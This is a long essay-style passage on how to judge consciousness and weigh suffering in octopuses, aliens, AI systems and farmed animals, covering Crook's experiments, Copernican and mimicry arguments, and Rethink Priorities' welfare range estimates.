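In Crook's experiment, the eight octopuses injected with acid later avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while the seven injected with only salt water showed no clear change. Crook gave the injections outside the chambers and let the animals recover before putting them inside, so the acid group must have linked the chamber with the aftermath of the injection rather than with the needle.

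During the 20 minutes after the acid, every octopus given it kept grooming the spot with its beak and stripped away a small patch of skin. The others groomed briefly or not at all. In earlier research, octopuses with pinched, crushed or cut skin groomed their wounds for a long time but never stripped the skin. Crook suggests that stripping may have evolved to release venom after a sting. If so, the octopus's brain may register the kind of injury as well as its location.

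In a second experiment, Crook injected other octopuses with either acid or salt water and kept them in the chamber they preferred. She then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot and moved them to the chamber they had liked less. The acid group came to prefer that chamber but the salt-water group did not, so lidocaine doesn't seem to be pleasant in itself.

Crook also recorded signals in the nerves that run from the arms to the brain. After an injection of acid, these nerves stayed active for more than half an hour, until lidocaine quickly stopped the activity.

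A reflex can make an arm pull away from acid without any memory, but it can't explain why these animals changed where they went hours later. The injury evidently put them into a lasting state that they treated as bad.

Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, describe two gaps in the evidence. First, as Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues had already identified, no octopus received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine. The octopuses given acid had a bad experience in the first chamber, so they may have moved to the second just to avoid it, even if the lidocaine brought no relief. A group given acid and then salt water would have shown how much of the change was due to avoidance alone. Second, Crook recorded the nerve signals after removing the brain, so the recordings show what the arms send towards the brain but not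 what the brain does with it.

Some biologists think the layout of the octopus's brain makes pain unlikely. *Designing Brains for Pain* points out that octopuses still swim away from harm, and still learn from electric shocks, after losing a part of the brain that might have produced pain. If these responses involve pain, several separate regions must each be able to produce it, which the paper argues is unlikely given their wiring. But an animal with much of its nervous system in its arms might well process injury in more than one place, and we would expect a single centre for pain mainly because we have studied vertebrates.

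Birch notes that this study leaves open whether the animals felt anything, and even a complete experiment of this kind would do the same. Crook's results are still much better evidence of consciousness than a general likeness in appearance would be, because they show that an injury affects an octopus's attention, learning and choices much as pain affects a mammal's. How strongly they support the view that octopuses are conscious depends on whether consciousness has to do with those effects or with the tissue that produces them.

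### A presumption in favour of aliens

With an octopus we can at least appeal to distant common ancestors and to nerve cells. An intelligent alien might have neither. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, nevertheless argue that we should presume such an alien to be conscious. They call a being "behaviourally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and they use these words only for patterns of behaviour, so that they don't imply any experience. Their argument has four steps:

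1. Behaviourally sophisticated beings have arisen, or will arise, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
2. Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that humans are not specially privileged among these beings with respect to consciousness.
3. If some of them are conscious and others are not, we should expect an important difference between the two groups.
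4. So we should presume that a behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious unless we have a specific reason to doubt it.

The second step adapts the Copernican principle in astronomy, that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe. A specific reason to doubt that the aliens are conscious might be that they can't learn flexibly, or that they turn out to be solid wood inside.

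A simpler argument would be that consciousness best explains sophisticated behaviour. Schwitzgebel rejects this in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) because people keep their balance while walking mostly without conscious control, and chess computers beat experts without any consciousness. The argument also assumes what a sceptic about alien consciousness doubts, which is that consciousness best explains the aliens' behaviour.

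The first step of the Copernican argument requires only one such species per billion galaxies. A survey of scientific estimates found a median of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy, although some astrobiologists think that ours may be the only one. If it is, there are no other such species to compare with ours.

One objection to the second step is that everything is special in some respect. For example, any particular sequence of five cards has a less than one in 300 million chance of being dealt. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush still needs an explanation in a way that a mixed hand does not, and that being the only conscious species would be like being dealt a royal flush.

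A deeper problem is whether we can treat ourselves as a random sample. Suppose there are a thousand sophisticated species, and either all of them are conscious or only one is. If humans are like a species drawn at random, the chance of drawing a conscious one is 1 if all are conscious and 1/1,000 if only one is. Our being conscious would then favour the first hypothesis by a thousand to one. But perhaps only conscious beings can wonder whether they are conscious. If so, anyone who asks the question will find that they are conscious under either hypothesis, so our consciousness favours neither.

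Schwitzgebel and Pober compare humans with everything that behaves like an observer, because they see that their principle would be useless if they compared us only with other conscious observers. To support this choice, Schwitzgebel imagines a third species that tests others with a consciousness detector. If one species after another failed and humans then passed, the testers would rightly be astonished, since they didn't pick humans for being conscious. It is less clear that we can adopt the testers' point of view about ourselves. If we can't, the argument no longer supports odds of a thousand to one, but it still supports a more modest point, that anyone who thinks only Earth's biology produces consciousness needs to give a reason.

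The similarity account of "conscious" suggests another objection. A metal bar in Paris once defined the metre, so it was no coincidence that the bar was a metre long. If "conscious" refers to whatever human states have in common, it is likewise no coincidence that humans are conscious and most aliens aren't. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a related suggestion from Geoffrey Lee, that aliens might have other properties just as valuable as consciousness. They could then apply the principle to the whole family of such properties. This saves the argument but weakens its conclusion, which becomes a presumption that the aliens have either consciousness or something equally significant.

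The third step is necessary because the second allows that only a tenth of sophisticated species are conscious, in which case we would be only mildly lucky to be among them. But a sceptic could accept the third step and say that the important difference is having neurons. Schwitzgebel and Pober see no reason to believe this. That is enough to justify a presumption against it, though biologists could overturn that presumption with good evidence about what neurons do.

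### Systems that copy the signs of consciousness

Some chatbots and robots already seem sophisticated, but Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that the same presumption does not apply to systems designed to copy the outward signs of consciousness. Similarly, a stranger's returning a lost wallet is weaker evidence of honesty if he knew that a film crew was waiting to reward anyone who returned it. He may be just as honest, but the audience and the reward are enough to explain what he did.

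They base their account on mimicry in nature. A monarch butterfly's wing pattern warns birds that it is toxic, and in the standard example, the viceroy evolved a similar pattern because birds avoid monarchs. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic and the bird is the receiver. The mimic has its pattern because of how the receiver reacts to the resemblance, not because it is toxic. A toy that says "hello" works the same way. When a person says the word, it normally indicates an intention to greet someone, but the toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children would respond.

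A consciousness mimic is a system that shows apparent signs of consciousness because someone modelled them on another being's signs, for an audience that treats those signs as evidence of consciousness in the original. The argument is then short:

1. When a mimic displays a copied sign, the sign is not normally enough to show that the mimic has what the sign indicates in the model.
2. Many AI systems are consciousness mimics.
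3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from the features that would normally indicate consciousness in a human.

The conclusion is that one kind of evidence fails, not that the systems lack consciousness.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay *AI Mimics and AI Children* objects to the first premise on the grounds that a parrot is a mimic and is surely conscious. That is true, but we believe the parrot is conscious because of its other behaviour, its nervous system and its relation to other animals, not because it says "hello".

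A better objection is that copying something well enough may require having it. For example, the easiest way to act for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this, and say that a mimic could deceive a godlike judge only by acquiring the real feature. But human audiences are easier to deceive. A defender of AI consciousness would have to show that some particular behavior can't be produced without experience, which is hard to do without a theory of consciousness.

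The second premise is strongest for language models in the first stage of training, when they are trained only to match human text. If people had written different things, the model would answer differently, even if the rest of the world were the same. Children also learn to speak by imitation, but a child who says "dog" in front of a dog is usually reporting what she sees, and her cries are direct signs of distress.

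Later stages of training make the premise less secure. Developers also reward models for correct answers and for achieving goals, so imitation no longer explains everything the models do. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that it still explains why the models' output resembles ours, but they agree that the argument would not apply to systems trained mainly by success in the world. The argument therefore gives us good reason to discount a chatbot's statement that it is sad, but less reason to discount skilful planning that developers produced by rewarding results. Skilful planning is also part of the reason for presuming that the aliens are conscious.

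The two arguments are also in tension, because if AI systems are behaviourally sophisticated but not conscious, humans are special among sophisticated beings after all. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer three responses: mimics may be rare in the universe as a whole, the principle could exclude them, or we could stay undecided about whether they are conscious. Excluding mimics seems reasonable, because we have an independent explanation of why they seem like us.

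Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we shouldn't apply the same behavioural tests to aliens and robots. We don't know what matters to consciousness, so we have to consider why each of them behaves as it does. They don't claim that origin itself determines whether something is conscious. If an alien and a robot were the same in every way that matters to consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would.

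### Whether consciousness needs our biology

*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, also by Pober and Schwitzgebel, considers the suggestion that consciousness requires our kind of biology. A property is substrate flexible to the extent that things made of different materials can have it. Being a cup is fairly flexible, because people can make cups from glass or clay, though not from air. The more precisely we describe a property, the less flexible it becomes. For example, people can make a corkscrew from many materials, but they can make a moulded plastic corkscrew only from plastic.

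They argue that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, that these species have substantially different chemistries, and that some of those with different chemistries are conscious. It follows that consciousness can occur in substantially different materials.

The second premise relies on research into possible forms of life. Organisms on Earth build their proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but there are around 10<sup>54</sup> possible sets, and a partial search found thousands that seem to work about as well. Life in sulphuric acid might use silicon widely, although chemists consider it almost impossible for silicon to replace carbon as the backbone of large molecules. The third premise is the Copernican principle again, so the same objections apply.

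The conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because Pober and Schwitzgebel count a difference in basic chemical building blocks as substantial. An alien with cells much like ours but different amino acids would count as substantially different, yet we would learn very little from it about computer chips. Pober would assume that present-day chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel would leave the question open.

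The opposing position developed in response to the case in which surgeons gradually replace a woman's neurons with silicon chips. If each chip did exactly what the neuron it replaced did, she would report no change, which suggests that she would still be conscious. Block, Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Rosa Cao reply that no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. A neuron responds to many chemicals through tens of thousands of channels in its membrane. Nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes, also affects what neurons do, as do blood flow and supporting cells. Anything that reproduced all of this would probably have to be a living neuron.

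Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this reply and grant that humanlike consciousness may need something very close to human biology. But it doesn't follow that all consciousness does. The failure of the silicon brain shows at most that one way of building a conscious machine won't work. It is not evidence about a being that is organised differently and has experiences quite unlike ours.

Block also argued in 2025 that likeness to humans, at the right level of functional or biological description, is the only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else. If he is right, we could never have good enough reason to believe in experience very unlike ours, though such experience might still exist. The Copernican argument is meant to supply a reason that doesn't rely on this likeness, so its success depends largely on whether we can see ourselves as a random sample.

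The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness depends on living matter, perhaps on the way organisms continually produce and maintain themselves. This would exclude today's computers, but it wouldn't obviously exclude aliens with a strange chemistry, since they could maintain themselves too. Pober and Schwitzgebel add that nobody has given clear grounds for treating self-maintenance as a strict requirement.

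### Two opposite errors

People who use resemblance to humans as evidence of consciousness can overlook a conscious being because it is unlike us, and so fail to notice its suffering. They can also attribute consciousness to something that seems like us but has no experiences, which could lead people to make sacrifices for it.

The first error is easy to make when an animal has been little studied. Schnell and colleagues, in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), judged groups of cephalopods by eight criteria for sentience. Nautiluses, which have shells and are distant relatives of octopuses, met only one. But few scientists have studied them, and whenever a group didn't meet a criterion, it was because positive evidence was lacking, not because the researchers were confident that the group had failed. A reader who took the scores as a ranking would confuse how much we know about an animal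 with how likely it is to feel anything.

Requiring a closer resemblance to humans makes us more likely to overlook consciousness in beings unlike us. It may not even stop us from attributing consciousness to machines that lack it, because a chatbot can pass a demanding test of conversation that every octopus would fail. It is more useful to ask why the resemblance exists. Octopuses didn't evolve to tend their wounds to impress humans, so when they do it as a mammal might, the behaviour's effect on us can't explain the likeness. A chatbot's complaint of pain sounds far more human, but its words are modelled on ours, so it is weaker evidence of pain than the octopus's grooming.

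This helps mainly with the second error. Schwitzgebel and Pober try to reduce the first error by extending their presumption to simpler aliens that are about as complex as the animals we already consider conscious. Neither the analogy nor the presumption would support attributing consciousness to a being with unfamiliar behaviour and no obvious complexity, even if it was conscious.

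## How much the suffering of a less conscious or differently conscious being counts

Even if tests persuade us that a carp probably feels pain, we still don't know how much its pain counts compared with a person's. The carp might feel pain less intensely than we do, be less conscious, or not be conscious at all. It might also have a lower moral status, so that its pain would matter less even if it felt just as bad. People often combine these reasons into one overall discount, which makes it easy to count one of them twice.

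### Four discounts for one carp

A fish hook tears a carp's mouth, and another hook tears a woman's lip. Let the badness of her pain be 100. With invented numbers, someone might work out the weight of the carp's pain like this:

| Reason for a discount | Assumption | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt intensity | The carp's pain feels half as intense | 0.5 | 50 |
| Degree of consciousness | The carp is half as conscious | 0.5 | 25 |
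| Probability of consciousness | There is a 60% chance that carp are conscious | 0.6 | 15 |
| Moral status | Equal pain matters half as much in a carp | 0.5 | 7.5 |

If a bystander can help either the woman or ten carp, this calculation favours the woman, because ten carp count for only 75.

The probability describes how sure we are that carp are conscious. If we learned that they are, we would drop the 0.6, and if we learned that they aren't, the result would fall to zero. The probability also affects the bystander's risk. If ten carp definitely feel mild pain, her help benefits all of them. But if she is unsure whether carp feel anything, there is a 40% chance that helping all ten does no good, since presumably either all carp are conscious or none are.

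Someone who applies the discount for moral status thinks we would have less reason to relieve the carp's pain even if the two pains felt exactly the same.

The discount for degree of consciousness causes the problem. To apply it, we need to know what a less conscious being, such as the carp, has less of. Perhaps its experiences are less intense, but the discount for intensity already covers that, so applying both counts the same difference twice. Without the repeated discount, each carp counts for 15 and ten count for 150, so the bystander should help the carp.

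The carp might also be less conscious because its experience is less complex. But a migraine that drives out every other thought may be a simpler experience than a pleasant walk through a market, and people don't care less about the migraine for that reason.

Someone could still claim that a woman has more experience than a carp even when their pains are equally intense, just as a bucket holds more salt than a cup of equally salty water. Degree of consciousness would then need its own place in the table. Anyone filling it in would need a way to measure the amount of experience separately from its intensity, and a reason to think that a larger amount makes pain worse. Phi is the most developed attempt at such a measure, but it is unclear what phi measures. *Dimensions of animal wellbeing* addresses the broader question of which features of consciousness contribute to an animal's wellbeing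 and which we can ignore in ethics.

### Whether equal pains count equally

Most people think it is worse to kill a person with a week to live than to kill a cow with ten contented years ahead. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan attributes this to the person's higher moral status and asks whether her pain also matters more than an equal pain in an animal.

His main example is an imaginary being that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, hopes or fears. He calls it an "unconnected individual" because nothing in its mind connects it to its own past or future. McMahan thinks nothing important would change if it ceased to exist and an identical being had the rest of its experiences instead. He concludes that the being doesn't matter in itself, although its pain is bad and we have a reason to stop it. (He says that it has "moral standing" but no "moral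 status", a narrower use of "moral status" than Chalmers's.) He thinks a person does matter in herself, and he finds it hard to believe that our reason not to hurt her is only as strong as our reason not to cause the same pain in an unconnected individual.

Suppose the unconnected individual's pain has a badness of 100 and the person's has a badness of 90. If only the pain counts, we should relieve the unconnected individual's pain. If the person's status doubles the weight of her pain, it counts for 180, and we should relieve hers instead. Kagan also uses multipliers, but he sets the person's at 1 and gives animals fractions, so the pain of an animal with half a person's status gets half the weight. McMahan prefers multipliers of 1 or more, because then no pain counts for less than its own badness. Both scales give the same answer when we are choosing between two victims, because only the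 ratio between their multipliers matters.

The philosopher David DeGrazia, on the other side, asks how intelligence could affect how much a given amount of pain matters. Singer says "pain is pain". Both can accept that the same injury often does more harm to a person. It can keep her from doing what she wants, and abuse in childhood can spoil decades of later life. Pain can also be worse if she knows it will continue, or easier to bear if she knows it will soon stop. McMahan sets these effects aside to ask whether status matters when the pain itself is equal.

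McMahan's example is weaker support than it seems. A being without desires can't want its pain to stop. McMahan stipulates that the pain is aversive, but readers may find this hard to keep in mind and instead imagine something closer to the pain that some patients on morphine say no longer bothers them. They would then be judging a milder pain, not an equal pain in a being of lower status.

McMahan is also drawn to the opposing view. He once had kidney stones, and the pain seemed to fill his whole mind and suppress all thought. He thinks a dog could have almost exactly the same experience. If a stranger who could relieve only one of them tossed a coin and the dog won, McMahan could complain that humans should favor other humans, or that the pain was keeping him from more than it kept the dog from. He doubts he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher moral status.

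But McMahan still leans towards thinking that status matters, because he sees no fundamental difference between reasons not to kill and reasons not to cause suffering. In another example, surgeons can save a 20-year-old only with an organ from a young pig or from a dying man who has a few days left and refuses to be killed. McMahan thinks they should kill the pig, even though it would lose ten years of life and the man only a few days. He argues that if status can strengthen our reason not to take away someone's future good, it would be odd if it had no effect on our reason not to inflict something bad in itself.

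This argument applies better to causing pain than to relieving it. The dying man's refusal is a large part of why killing him would be wrong, and a person can also refuse to be hurt. But a stranger who relieves the dog's pain first hasn't overridden anyone's refusal. McMahan concludes, with some discomfort, that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's equal suffering, but probably not much less. He also notes that ranking beings by their psychological capacities has the drawback that the ranking would apply among humans too.

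### Estimating how much an animal can suffer

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, adopted as a working assumption DeGrazia and Singer's view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. It also assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of good and bad experiences. Its researchers then tried to estimate how good and how bad different animals' experiences can get. They call the difference between an animal's best and worst possible states its welfare range, and set the human range at 1.

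To illustrate how to use such a number, they suppose that welfare ranges from −50 to 50 in humans and from −5 to 5 in hens. A hen averages −2.5 in a conventional cage and −1.25 in a cage-free system, so a year in the cage-free system is an improvement of 1.25. A year of healthy human life is worth 50, so the change is worth 0.025 healthy human years per hen, and forty hens would gain as much in a year as one person gains from a year of healthy life.

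Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might go with it. They started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or letting them compare options on a common scale. This led to a list of over 100 traits, including parental care, a concept of oneself, and the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how they turned the list into estimates:

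1. Reviewers judged from published research whether each of 11 farmed species has each trait. "Likely yes" became a probability between 0.75 and 1, "lean yes" one between 0.5 and 0.75, and so on. "Unknown" became zero.
2. A computer simulated each species 10,000 times, using these probabilities to decide at random which traits it had.
3. The program added up the traits, counting those that the researchers were most confident about five times as much as the rest.
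4. It divided the animal's score by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
5. It adjusted the result for a 28% chance that welfare depends on how fast an animal can see a light flicker, a possible sign of how much experience it packs into a second.
6. It multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

The researchers used several formulas and gave them equal weight. The choice of formula can change the result considerably. Suppose there are five traits, one of which counts for 5 and the others for 1 each. Humans score 9. An animal with the important trait and two others scores 7, so its range is 7/9, or 0.78. One of the formulas cubes the scores before dividing, which gives 343/729, or 0.47. If the animal has a 50% chance of being sentient, both results are halved, to 0.39 and 0.24.

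These are some of the estimates that Rethink Priorities published in 2023, with the median probabilities of sentience that Duffy reports:

| Animal | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.97 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.90 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.78 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.33 |
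| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.42 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.33 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.22 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.04 |

The median of 0.332 is an estimate of how intense a chicken's experiences can be at a given time relative to a person's, discounted for doubt about whether chickens are sentient. It doesn't account for how long each lives, and it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

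The median for pigs is almost six times the median for carp, but much of the gap reflects doubt about whether carp are sentient. As a rough check, dividing each median by the probability of sentience gives about 0.53 for pigs and about 0.27 for carp. Anyone who discounts the published numbers again for the chance that carp feel nothing counts that doubt twice.

Rethink Priorities has more confidence in its broad comparisons than in its median estimates. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it gives a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another. Bob Fischer, who led the work, writes in *New Open Access Book* that the main result is that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human pains.

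### Where likeness to humans enters

Setting the human range at 1 doesn't by itself bias the comparison. If we set the pig's range at 1 instead, the human range would be about 1.9, and the ratio between them would be the same. Likeness to humans affects the result through the list of traits. Humans are assumed to get full marks, so no animal can outscore them on a simple count, and an octopus gets no credit for abilities that humans lack.

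Suppose human researchers list ten human traits and find that an alien species has six of them. The aliens do the same and find that humans have six of theirs. Each team would estimate the other species' range at 0.6 of its own. The estimates can't both be right, because if the aliens' range is 0.6 of ours, ours is about 1.7 times theirs.

Other parts of the method can raise an animal's result above 1. Some animals see faster flicker than humans do. One formula also divides traits related to pleasure and pain by traits related to thinking, so having fewer thinking-related traits can raise an animal's result. But these parts don't remove humans' advantage in the rest of the method.

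Rethink Priorities uses an animal's resemblance to humans only as evidence of how intense the animal's feelings can be. Researchers could therefore correct the organization's list of traits by showing that one of them is unrelated to intensity.

Browning argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that data alone can't settle comparisons of welfare between animals. Suppose a zookeeper can improve the enclosure of either one lion or ten lungfish, and in a trial the lion's behaviour changes more. The lion may have gained more welfare, or lions may simply show the same gain more clearly. To choose between these explanations, the keeper has to assume that the animals are similar in some respect, and she can't check that assumption by taking more measurements of the same sort.

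### Doubts about the estimates

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) argues that many people who use the project's estimates trust them too much. Some species may score low only because few scientists have studied them. The method also treats most traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. People also dispute whether many of the traits are relevant. Anxiety might widen the range of intensity an animal can feel, or it might just crowd out other feelings without making the worst ones more intense. Brobin adds that applying a logarithm or an exponential to the scores could give very different results.

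In a reply under Brobin's post, Fischer agreed with all these criticisms but pointed out that they would shift the estimates in different directions. Allowing for missing research would raise the estimates for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower some others. He called the models "toy models" and said that nobody should trust them on their own. He relies more on a general argument that if only the intensity of feelings matters, many impressive human abilities are irrelevant, and we should assume that species are similar until someone justifies a difference.

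This is a reasonable defence of the broad conclusion, but it means the numbers provide little independent support for it. Researchers who assume differences are small until they find evidence otherwise will tend to conclude that they are small when evidence is scarce. Evidence is scarcest where they need it most, since many of the traits that scientists know least about involve feelings, according to Rethink Priorities.

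The estimate for salmon shows how arbitrary some of the inputs are. Its median is lower than the median estimate for bees, which the researchers themselves find implausible. They kept the result because they worried about favouring vertebrates and had no principled way to adjust it. Duffy reports that the team had no earlier estimate of how likely salmon or carp are to be sentient, so it used the figures for crabs as a starting point, which is one likely cause of the low result.

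*Weighing Animal Welfare*, the 2024 book that came out of the project, keeps the basic method, but some of its results are very different. Its figure for shrimp is about 0.27, compared with a median of 0.031 in the earlier estimates, while the figure for pigs fell slightly to 0.44. One change was to give a tenth of the weight to a model in which all sentient animals have the same range as humans. The earlier estimates left this model out because critics might have said it favoured animals. Including it gives any sentient animal a range of at least 0.1, however few of the traits it has.

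People who reject hedonism may think humans have more at stake because they can also gain or lose friendship, knowledge and achievement. *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are still a large part of welfare on most theories, so switching to another theory would probably change the estimated differences by less than a factor of ten. A change of that size is small when comparing a human with a silkworm, but it is large when comparing a human with a pig and could easily reverse a decision.

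### When there is no fact about whether an animal is conscious

The method's last step, multiplying by the probability of sentience, assumes that each animal is either sentient or not. If Birch is right, there may be no fact about whether a crow is sentient.

A probability doesn't describe a borderline case of consciousness. Suppose two people bet on whether a certain man is bald, and he turns out to be a borderline case. Neither of them wins. Calling this a 50% chance of baldness would be a mistake, because there is no undiscovered fact that would settle the bet. Similarly, a biologist who gives a crow a 50% chance of being conscious should expect enough further knowledge to move her towards 0 or 100%. If the crow is a borderline case, that knowledge wouldn't move her towards either.

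Probabilities are useful partly because errors average out. Imagine 100 species that each have a 50% chance of being conscious, independently of the others. About 50 of them will be conscious, so someone who gives each species half weight will get the total about right. Now imagine 100 species that, like the crow, have the function that goes with consciousness in humans but not the tissue. If "conscious" refers to the function, all 100 are conscious, and if it refers to the tissue, none are, so half weight gives the wrong total on either meaning.

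Giving the crow half weight as a compromise, because it meets one of the two standards, would make its weight depend on how we list the standards. If we describe the function in three slightly different ways and count each as a standard, a crow that fits all three meets three standards out of four. Its weight rises to 0.75 although nothing about the crow has changed.

Giving an animal's suffering intermediate weight makes more sense when the animal is borderline because it has only part of what consciousness requires, such as a workspace that broadcasts weakly. The weight could then at least increase with the strength of the broadcast, though setting it would still be a moral decision, not a measurement of the animal's pain. A crow's workspace, by contrast, may work perfectly, and if "conscious" is defined in a way that includes crows, an injured crow could be in agony.

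In practice, people will be uncertain whether a case is indeterminate. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that crows are definitely conscious, a 10% chance that they definitely aren't, and a 50% chance that there is no fact. If a crow's injury would have a badness of 50 were the crow definitely conscious, its expected weight is

0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × *k* × 50 = 20 + 25*k*

where *k* is the share of full weight that she gives to indeterminate cases. The result is 20 if *k* is 0 and 45 if *k* is 1. Evidence about crows can change her probabilities, but it can't tell her what *k* should be. If she reported only a single "probability of consciousness", she would hide that choice inside it.

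She may not need to settle *k* for every decision. If a vet can spare the crow this injury with a burden on people of 5 on the same scale, the treatment is worth doing even if *k* is 0. If the burden is 30, it is worth doing only if *k* is more than 0.4, and she has to decide how much an indeterminate case should count.
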